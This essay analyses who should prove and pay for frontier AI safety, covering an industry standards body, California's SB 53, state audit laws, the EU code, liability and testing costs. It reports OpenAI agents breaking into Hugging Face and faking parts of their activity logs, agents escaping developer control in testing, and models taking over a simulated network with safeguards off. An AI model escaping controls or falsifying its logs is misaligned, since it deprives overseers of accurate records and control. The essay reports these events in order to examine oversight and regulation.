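*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's later reporting, gives the most detail on the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The organization would accredit auditors, support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents and spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The founders hoped to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027, but by early December there was no public sign that they had. They hadn't decided whether it would test models itself, which could duplicate the work of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

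Accreditation could keep out incompetent auditors, but it would not be enough to make the others honest. The regulator had certified all of Gujarat's auditors, and many still invented their results. If three large developers ran the authority, auditors would depend on their clients for licences as well as fees. The people the founders discussed as scientific advisers included Paul Christiano and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, though it isn't clear whether anyone had approached them. If Barnes accepted, she would be advising the body that accredits auditors while running an organisation that might want accreditation.

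The founders' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA has powers that a voluntary association of developers would lack. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and the SEC has to approve its rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that these kinds of design choices would decide whether such a body could work for AI.

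Other developers are wary. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear the authority would set standards that only its founders could easily meet, so a careful small developer could fail for lack of money or lawyers.

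The authority could still collect a levy from its members, assign each of them an accredited auditor at random and pay a government laboratory to repeat a fifth of the tests. No single developer can do this alone. The arrangement would copy most of the Gujarat reform, and the members could agree to it without waiting for Congress. They would have to give up choosing their own auditors, which a careless developer should be more reluctant to do than a careful one.

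## Proof that governments require or gather themselves

Customers and investors can only ask a developer for evidence, and an auditor needs the developer's permission to look for it. A government, by contrast, can order developers to disclose what they know, order them to meet a standard or undergo an audit, or test their models itself. All three are screening, since the government moves first. But a developer that has no choice reveals nothing about its type by complying, so outsiders have to learn from the content of the disclosure or the results of the audit or test.

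### What compliance reveals

In the earlier example, a careful developer could prove it was careful with 50 units of signal, which cost it $1 million each and would have cost a careless developer $2 million each. If a law requires 20 units from everyone, both developers comply, and buyers can no longer use those 20 units to tell them apart. The careless developer would still pay up to $100 million more to be trusted, which is enough for another 50 units. The careful developer therefore has to reach 70 units instead of 50, which costs it an extra $20 million.

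The law works better if the required work makes models safer. Suppose this work closes half the gap between the two developers' models, so that being trusted is worth only $50 million extra. The careful developer then needs only 25 further units to distinguish itself, and its total falls to 45. In both cases, doing more than the law requires still signals care, as long as the extra work costs a careless developer more than a careful one.

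A required disclosure can also be informative, because results can differ even when every developer must take the test, just as students' marks differ on a final exam. In an earlier example, customers could not be sure what a developer's silence meant, because only half of developers had run the test. If a law makes every developer run it and publish the result, customers can see which models failed.

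Governments have to require companies to test their models as well as publish the results. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly.

### What the laws require

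The main American and European rules differ in how much they leave to the developer.

| Law | What it requires | Who receives the proof | Who pays for it at first | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on new models and serious incidents | The public and a state office | Developer | In force since January 2026 |
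| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | An outside auditor; the law also covers publication of results | Developer | Enacted in 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors register with the state, which will help set their standards | The state | Auditors and taxpayers | Enacted; registry due by 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies how to license auditors | The legislature | Taxpayers | Enacted; a licensing bill may follow in early 2027 |
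| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers assess and reduce severe risks, and report on models and incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Developer | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose information. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the report on each new model must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular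 summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a draft that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The final law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to use any.

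SB 53 doesn't set a required level of safety either. Each developer must write and follow its own framework. A strict framework is a better signal than it was before 2026, because breaking it can now bring a fine as well as bad publicity. But a developer can reduce that risk by promising little, and it can weaken a promise later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore learn more from how much a developer promises than from the fact that it has a framework.

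The law also protects employees who assess these risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. That gives outsiders a source of information that the company's management does not control.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes how California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices while giving the state ways to check what they say. The report concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and has to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

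### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a task for a long time without help, and that this model lacked it (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. The watchdog could hold OpenAI to a published framework, but the dispute was about the meaning of OpenAI's own document and a property that OpenAI itself had measured.

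A larger test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Arnold and Llerena explain why the law may not have applied. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury. For the fourth, a model must deceive its developer to escape controls or monitoring, do so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack may have met the first two conditions, but it injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so the third was harder to establish. New York and Illinois define these incidents in the same way.

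This definition makes developers settle the hardest question before they have to report anything. Officials usually need the details of an incident to judge whether it points to a greater risk. In this case, more evidence of deception emerged in late August, when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. By then the state had said that no report was due.

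Even that investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. A state with the power to order an audit could have set a wider scope.

It is hard to tell whether developers are obeying SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any developer was obeying it. In December the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office was monitoring compliance.

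Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly reports that combine information about incidents and leave out names. The reports may help legislators see which dangers are growing, but customers won't be able to use them to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

### Preparing for compulsory audits

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits of leading developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That is plausible, since the bill had several triggers for state involvement, but Wiener was defending his own bill while running for Congress.

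California has since started by regulating the auditors. SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations, which would check developers' safety practices, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits. The register need not be fully operating until 1 January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Neither law requires frontier developers to commission an audit.

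Illinois already requires the audits. The Transparency Coalition lists it with California and Virginia. *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists Connecticut instead of Illinois, apparently because it counts states that recognise auditors rather than states that require audits. WilmerHale also describes a narrower California law, SB 1119, that does require independent audits of how companion chatbots treat children. A child harmed by a violation can sue under that law, whereas only the attorney general can enforce SB 53.

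Two bills introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would go further. The Assure Act would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The Keeping Human Control of AI Act would make the largest developers publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to safety and how much to making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the figures (Focal News, 2026, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*). Outsiders could then check a pledge of computing power like the one OpenAI made to its safety team in 2023.

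The second bill would also cap the share of computing power that developers use for AI systems that build better AI systems. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes it as an attempt to slow AI development. State Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author, said the cost of the independent evaluation was still undecided.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. The strictest duties apply to models that could pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

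A developer that follows the code sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each such model. It also has outside evaluators test each model, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer pays for this work. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

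Under the code, developers should report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if no one has died. The code seems more likely than SB 53 to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, although one of the two OpenAI models involved had not been released in Europe or anywhere else. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows European officials to share confidential information with other governments under an agreement, so American officials might learn of incidents that their own states' laws do not cover.

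Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is a weak signal, because a developer that refuses still has to comply with the Act and may face more questions about how it does so. A careless developer could therefore sign to avoid those questions. Meta said it refused because the code went further than the Act, an objection that a careful developer might share.

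### Making false claims expensive

If the law punishes lying, a developer's announcement that its model is safe works like a warranty, because it costs the developer more if the claim is false.

The penalty for a false claim has to be large to deter it. Suppose the claim would earn a careless developer trust worth $100 million, and there is a 20% chance that someone proves it false. The fine must then exceed $500 million. At the same odds, SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation has an expected cost of $200,000, and the original maximum of $10 million would have raised that only to $2 million. The EU's maximum for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, an expected cost of $300 million.

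Very large fines can also frighten honest developers. If a careful developer had a 1% chance of wrongly receiving the $1.5 billion fine, making a safety claim would cost it $15 million on average, and it might say less. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a careful developer that makes a mistake, but it could also protect a careless one that never looked for evidence against its claim.

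American securities law can impose much larger costs, and it covers interviews and blog posts as well as share filings. Suppose a false safety claim adds 2% to the value of a company worth $1 trillion, and a tenth of the shares change hands before the truth comes out. The buyers have overpaid by $2 billion and can try to recover it. The SEC can also bring cases. In March 2024 two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay it a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI.

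Investors who sue over an interview or blog post generally have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts also tend to regard remarks like "safety is our priority" as too vague to mislead anyone, which gives developers another reason to avoid precise claims. Investors also have nothing to recover if a lie endangers the public without affecting the share price.

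States have used consumer law too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had ignored safety warnings and not made ChatGPT's dangers clear. The Florida Attorney General's complaint relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the case the first such suit by a state. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded more information about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

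California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, outsiders who relied on OpenAI's own incident reports knew of at most a third of the incidents. The state needed an investigation, backed by a subpoena, to get the larger number.

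The state bases its case on its general unfair competition law and on public nuisance. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI foundation and the company. If a court counted each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents as one violation, the total would be about $265,000. California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement, which could raise the total to billions of dollars. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct and to change its practices.

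No court has yet ruled on these claims. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major developer has found. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. Punishing a company that reports more than the law requires may lead its rivals to report less. Bonta's case is stronger the more it concerns what OpenAI left out.

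### Testing at public expense

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models itself, on a budget of £66 million a year, or a little under £1 for each person in the country. Because taxpayers fund it, the institute does not need developers' fees and can publish results that help customers everywhere. Developers also get an expert test of their models for little more than the staff time they spend cooperating.

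On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had strengthened the network's defences and planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

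The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, but not how likely a customer is to get them to do it.

OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and AISI said its results supported the rating. A careless developer would be tempted to understate such a risk, since a high rating brings more scrutiny. AISI's test is good evidence that OpenAI didn't understate it here, but it provides little evidence about whether the company's safeguards are good enough for models this capable.

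AISI relies on developers to give it access before release and to let it test models without their safeguards. A developer that expects a bad result could delay access, offer a weaker version or refuse. AISI could publish the refusal, which would make the developer look bad if others had agreed, but AISI would still lack the evidence. The European Commission has legal powers to demand access, but it needs enough skilled staff to use them, and a developer may still know better than any official where its model is likely to fail.

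### Who has to prove it

Tests often can't establish whether a model is safe or dangerous, so it matters what happens in those cases. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

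American drug law puts the burden of proof on the maker. Since 1938 companies have had to submit evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. The company pays for the trials and usually a fee of more than $4 million for the application. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the data and can inspect the trial sites. If the evidence is inadequate, the company cannot sell the drug.

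Suppose a six-month delay to an AI model would cost society $5 billion in lost benefits but let the developer remove a flaw that might otherwise cause $1 trillion of damage. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 0.5%. If the best estimate is 5%, a regulator with the FDA's powers could hold the model back until the developer produced better evidence. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to persuade a judge that a danger with a 5% chance of happening was imminent, and the developer would hold much of the evidence.

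The burden of proof also affects a company's incentive to produce evidence. A drug company that withholds a trial result risks losing its approval, so it has a reason to disclose the result, much as sellers do in the theory of unravelling. If the government has to prove that an AI model is unsafe, the developer may be better off if nobody tests it.

There are good arguments for making the government go to court to block a product. Officials can block one for political reasons, and a judge can stop them. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military use. Delay also harms people who would have benefited from the product, as slow drug approvals can harm patients. A general-purpose model is also harder to test than a drug, because it has countless uses, while a drug trial tests one treatment for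 a particular disease. A law that demanded proof that a model could never cause a catastrophe would amount to a ban, because no developer could provide that proof.

Regulators can choose something in between. Makers of many medical devices need only show the FDA that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The European code's exemption from outside testing is similar. A developer could use such a route for a minor update but would have to produce new evidence for a much more capable model.

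### When weak rules backfire

A safety standard can make products less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer first invests in performance and safety, then the specialist adds to both, and they share the revenue. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

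In a simple example that considers only safety, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 40, which the two companies split equally, and adding x units costs either company x². Without regulation, each company adds 10 units.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | 300 | 300 |
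| Finished product must reach 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 320 | 64 |
| Developer must reach 12 | 12 | 10 | 22 | 296 | 340 |
| Developer must reach 12 and finished product 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 336 | 336 |

A minimum of 16 for the specialist makes the product less safe, even though it was already at 20. The developer knows the specialist has to reach 16 whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety, losing 80 in revenue but saving 100 in costs. The specialist then does only the minimum. With suitable standards for both companies, each can count on the other's contribution, and both earn more than they would without regulation.

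Laufer and colleagues prove that regulation can backfire in a wide class of cases with costs of this kind, whenever both companies would invest in performance and safety without it. This does not happen when the rule targets only the developer. SB 53 targets frontier developers, so the result isn't an argument against it. A law that regulated only hospitals' use of AI would be closer to the harmful case.

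The model assumes that the regulator can measure safety and strictly punish violations, and that safer products earn more. It doesn't include both careful and careless types, so it can't show whether a rule helps outsiders tell them apart. In the model, the specialist cannot make the system less safe, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model sometimes does.

### Why companies may want common rules

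Developers sometimes ask for regulation, which can look like a signal of care. A 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn suggests another reason. It assumes that being first to build AI as capable as people would be enormously valuable, that resources spent on speed can't be spent on safety, and that a catastrophe would hurt every company, whichever one caused it. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that companies in the model may keep racing even when they expect racing to leave them worse off.

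Suppose two companies could race for a prize of $12 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each of them $100 billion. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if one company races and 20% if both do. A company racing alone would expect to lose $3 billion, so neither would start if it were sure the other would stay out. But if one is already racing, the other expects to lose $15 billion by staying out and $14 billion by joining, because joining gives it an even chance of the prize. So it joins, and both expect to lose $14 billion. Both would gain from a rule that stopped them, even if neither cared about anyone else.

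The paper also finds that more competitors make the race riskier, and that a company that could credibly commit to going slowly would lead its rivals to slow down too. Limits on computing power don't always help, because when there are only a few companies, extra resources can improve safety by letting developers spend more on it without falling behind. These results depend on the companies taking the danger seriously. A company that thought a catastrophe impossible would have no such reason to want common rules, though it might still want rules that its rivals would find harder to meet.

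In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. The request is more informative than a general call for regulation, because the rule would have applied to OpenAI's own accident. But OpenAI made the request after the accident was public, and its rivals would have had to follow the same rule. It would have sent a stronger signal by following the rule at once, before its rivals had to.

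## Who ends up paying, and who should

Who ultimately bears the cost of proving a model safe depends on who can most easily refuse a deal, and on whether the cost grows with each sale. From 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, while British taxpayers already pay for tests that help customers everywhere. Neither fact shows who ultimately bears the cost, since a developer can pass a bill on to its customers and a customer can demand a discount. A careful developer can end up paying whether it signals that its model is safe or outsiders screen the model.

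### Passing the cost on

Suppose a law requires a $10 safety check for every licence sold. If many developers compete, the share of the $10 that reaches buyers as a higher price is

ρ = 1 / (1 + ε_D/ε_S)

Here ε_D, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply, ε_S, is the percentage by which developers increase sales when the price they receive rises by 1%. If ε_D is 0.5 and ε_S is 2, ρ is 0.8, so customers pay $8 more and developers absorb $2. If the elasticities are swapped, customers pay only $2 more.

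*Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) traces the principle that it makes no difference who physically pays to the 1870s. If the law made customers pay the $10 instead, they would offer less for each licence. In the first case, the developer's price would fall by $2, so customers would again be $8 worse off.

A hospital that has rebuilt its records system around one model will bear more of the cost than someone at home who can switch to another chatbot. Developers that are short of chips will also bear more of it for a while, because they cannot supply much more at any price.

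Frontier AI has only a few sellers, and Weyl and Fabinger show that having few sellers changes the result. Suppose a developer without rivals could give away 100,000 licences, and sells 1,000 fewer for every dollar it charges. Each licence costs $20 to supply. The developer's most profitable price is $60, at which it sells 40,000 licences and makes a profit of $1.6 million.

With a $10 check on each licence, the developer's most profitable price rises to $65, and it sells 35,000 licences. The checks cost $350,000 in total. The developer's profit falls by $375,000 and its customers are $187,500 worse off. Their combined loss of $562,500 is more than the cost of the checks because 5,000 customers who would have gained from a licence no longer buy one.

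### Why a fixed fee is different

Suppose instead that the developer pays $350,000 for a single audit of the model. The fee is the same whether the developer sells one licence or 40,000, so the most profitable price is still $60. The developer's profit falls by $350,000 and its customers lose nothing. A single audit therefore does less harm than checking every licence at the same total cost.

This holds only while the developer stays in business. If the audit costs more than the developer's $1.6 million profit, the developer will leave the market, and its customers will lose the $800,000 of value they got from their licences beyond what they paid. A company that hasn't yet launched may decide not to for the same reason. Any rivals can then charge more because they face less competition, so customers can end up paying for the audit even though its fee is fixed.

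Real companies don't always charge the price that earns them the most today. A developer that has kept its prices low to win customers may use an audit as a reason to raise them. A developer that expects to pay for an audit of every new model may also release fewer models.

### Illustration: a thousand tests or one

Suppose 1,000 business customers each spend $50,000 on similar tests of the same model, for a total of $50 million. A shared audit for $5 million would cost them $5,000 each and save $45 million altogether.

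A $5 million shared audit could also show more than one customer's $50,000 test. Showing that a model fails less than once in 100,000 uses takes 300,000 attempts. At $1.84 per attempt, the price in the Princeton-led tests, $50,000 buys about 27,000 attempts and $5 million buys about 2.7 million. If a thousand customers each spent $50,000 and kept their results private, together they would spend ten times the cost of the shared audit, and none would have enough attempts to show that failure rate.

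Some separate testing would still be worthwhile. If each of the 1,000 customers spends $10,000 of its budget testing questions about its own use, they would need $10 million for those tests and $5 million for the audit, and would save $35 million. Separate tests also protect against a bad auditor, whose mistake would mislead all the customers at once.

The customers may fail to organise the shared audit even if all of them want it. Suppose each of the 1,000 customers values the result at $20,000, or $20 million in total. The audit costs $5 million, so no customer would pay for it alone. If they agree to split the cost, each can save $5,000 by dropping out and reading the report when somebody passes it on. When half have dropped out, the others must pay $10,000 each. Once more than 750 have dropped out, each remaining customer's share exceeds $20,000, so they give up too.

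The developer can avoid this problem because it already bills all 1,000 customers. If they trust the auditor enough that an audit makes the model worth $20,000 more to each of them, the developer can pay $5 million for the audit and recover the money through higher prices.

### Illustration: one audit, two developers

A $5 million audit costs 0.05% of yearly revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $50 million. If the smaller developer would otherwise keep 8% of its revenue as profit, the audit turns a $4 million profit into a $1 million loss.

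Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups might give up on launching a product if they lacked the capacity for even a basic audit. A larger developer might then welcome an audit requirement, because it would cost the developer little and remove a rival.

Exempting small companies would solve this problem but could leave dangerous models unaudited, because a company with little revenue can still build one. A regulator could instead require a narrower audit for small companies. The lowest of the four assurance levels, at $300,000 to $600,000, would cost the smaller company 0.6% to 1.2% of its revenue but would detect less.

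Another option is to charge both companies the same share of revenue. Two $5 million audits would require a levy of about 0.1%. The large developer would pay about $9.95 million and the small one about $50,000, so the large company would pay for almost all of its rival's audit. It can reasonably object, but it also benefits if the audit prevents an accident, since a disaster at one company could lead to restrictions on all of them.

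### Safety for strangers

Customers will pay for safety that protects them, but have much less reason to pay for safety that protects other people. Suppose that each year a safeguard costs a developer $3 million and prevents $1 million of expected harm to its customers and $9 million to everyone else. The safeguard is worth more than three times its cost, but customers will pay at most $1 million extra for it. A developer that cares only about profit therefore won't install the safeguard unless someone makes the developer pay for the harm to everyone else.

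Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare AI with a car whose faulty brakes can injure pedestrians as well as the people inside. They also describe Microsoft's call for regulation of facial recognition. A company might prefer to build safeguards against misuse, but they may cost the company more than they benefit it if it isn't liable for misuse and its rivals don't have to build them too.

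Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from those that hurt other people. Market pressure adds to the law's deterrent when buyers are hurt, but does much less when the victims are other people. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from the compulsory insurance the article recommends, but the distinction doesn't depend on that recommendation.

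Customers are also at risk from an AI catastrophe, but each has little reason to pay to reduce that risk. One customer's decision to buy a safer model hardly changes the risk, and that customer is protected anyway if the others pay. Even if 100 million customers would each gain $10 from a lower risk, for a total benefit of $1 billion, each would still have an incentive to free-ride.

Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, which they call a worst case. Managers and employees often care about strangers, and so do some customers. Their concern may lead companies to pay for some protection, but relying on it would be risky in a market where a less scrupulous rival can charge less.

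### Why developers should pay

The argument for charging developers is that they hold the evidence, create the risk, and can reduce it at the lowest cost. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, add that developers profit from the risk. They compare AI with medicines, because drug companies pay fees towards the US government's review of their products under a 1992 law. Kalkar and her colleagues work for organisations involved in evaluating AI, which could gain if the market for evaluation grows.

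A developer holds the evidence about its model's safety, so it can affect how much an audit costs, though holding the evidence doesn't by itself oblige it to pay. If taxpayers pay an auditor by the hour, a developer with chaotic records can waste the auditor's time without paying for it. Charging the developer for the audit gives it a reason to keep its records in order and answer questions quickly.

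The second premise is about which models are worth building. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia article on liability, describe an activity worth 100 to the person who carries it out. Precautions cost 80 and still leave 30 in harm. If other people bear that harm, the person gains 20 but society loses 10. Similarly, a developer that doesn't pay for harm or for proof of safety may launch a model whose benefits don't cover its full cost.

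A developer should pay for the dangers it could have prevented, even when others contribute to the risk. If a hospital uses a model carelessly or a criminal misuses it, that is a good reason to make them pay too.

The third premise comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain his view that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them, insuring against them and running the legal system. This suggests placing the cost of an accident on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

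Suppose a developer could fix a flaw once for $2 million, while 1,000 hospitals would each have to spend $20,000 a year checking for it. The developer is the cheapest cost avoider, because the hospitals would spend $20 million in the first year. But suppose the errors arise only because one hospital uses an old scanner. If the hospital can adjust the scanner for $5,000, while the developer would have to spend $1 million to make its model work with every old machine, the hospital should pay.

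Developers will probably be the cheapest cost avoiders more often as AI agents act more independently. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, cites several studies that found developers tend to be in this position. Businesses that operate a model can do less to prevent harm when the model acts more independently, or when the developer knows much more about it than they do.

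*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) argues that waiting until after an accident to identify the cheapest cost avoider can leave neither party willing to prevent it. Suppose a developer could prevent a $10 million loss for $6 million, and a hospital could prevent it for either $4 million or $8 million. The developer doesn't know which, and thinks the two equally likely. If a court will make whoever had the cheaper precaution pay for the loss, the developer expects to lose $5 million by doing nothing, so it won't spend the $6 million. If the hospital's cost is $8 million and it also does nothing, the accident happens although preventing it was worthwhile.

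Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa propose regulation as the remedy. If a developer is fined for failing to take a precaution, whether or not an accident follows, it cannot rely on the hospital to take precautions in its place. The regulator must know which precautions to require, and the two acknowledge that they set aside the risk that companies will capture it.

They also assume that a precaution by either party is enough, but AI often needs precautions from both. A developer can make a model more reliable, and a hospital can train its staff to notice mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can each reduce harm, any party the law spares from liability will tend to invest too little. A 2026 Colorado law divides the blame for some discriminatory automated decisions between the developer and the business using the system, according to how much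 each was at fault (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026).

Preventing harm is also different from proving that a model is safe. The developer may be able to produce evidence of safety most cheaply, but outsiders have less reason to trust the developer's evidence than anyone else's. In Gujarat, plants hired their own auditors, who filed many false reports. Calabresi's argument therefore supports making the developer pay, but not letting the developer choose who checks its work.

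### Why buyers should pay

Buyers know how they will use a model, and the danger often depends on the use. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a company could use the same model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, but only the first use might need an independent evaluation. They want each evaluation to apply only to the version and setting that the evaluator examined. The company also has, or could collect, complaints, error logs and records of staff overruling the model.

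A buyer that pays for a test is testing someone else's model, and it can lose money if the test is too lenient. It may also accept less evidence for a harmless use, so nobody pays for more proof than the task requires. A developer paying for one general audit would find it hard to adjust the level of proof for thousands of customers.

The main practical objection is that buyers often cannot get the information they need. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. When state auditors asked for data, the agency did not provide all of it on time. Governments can reduce this problem by making developers share information. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models to give certain information to companies that build on those models.

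Buyers are also only partly independent of the models they have tested. An employer that uses AI to reject job applicants didn't build the model, but it chose to use it and may face lawsuits if an evaluator finds discrimination. If the employer picks the evaluator, it may want a lenient one, just as a developer would. The applicants bear much of the harm and have no say in the test.

Buyers should therefore pay to test how a model works in their own business, at least where they would bear most of the loss. If testing for the model's general dangers were also left to buyers, they would repeat one another's work or wait for others to pay for it, and they would have too little reason to look for harm to strangers.

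### Why the public should pay

Once someone has found a better way to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, every country and developer can use it at little extra cost. Charging for the method would exclude people who would benefit from it, but making it free leaves private companies with little reason to develop it. This is the usual argument for funding research with taxes.

Trout makes a similar point about safety research, which requires a large upfront investment and also helps competitors. Suppose a testing method would cost $20 million to develop and be worth $8 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $40 million, but none would pay for it alone. A government could pay for it or make the five share the cost.

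Many taxpayers never buy the model but could be harmed by it. A government can test for dangers to them without persuading any customer to pay for the tests.

Using taxes to fund safety tests seems unfair, because the possible victims pay for protection while shareholders keep the profits. We don't usually expect pedestrians to pay for testing a carmaker's brakes. Taxes can also pay for work that a developer would have done anyway. If a company would have spent $5 million on a test to satisfy its customers, and the government runs the test instead, the company saves $5 million and nobody is any safer.

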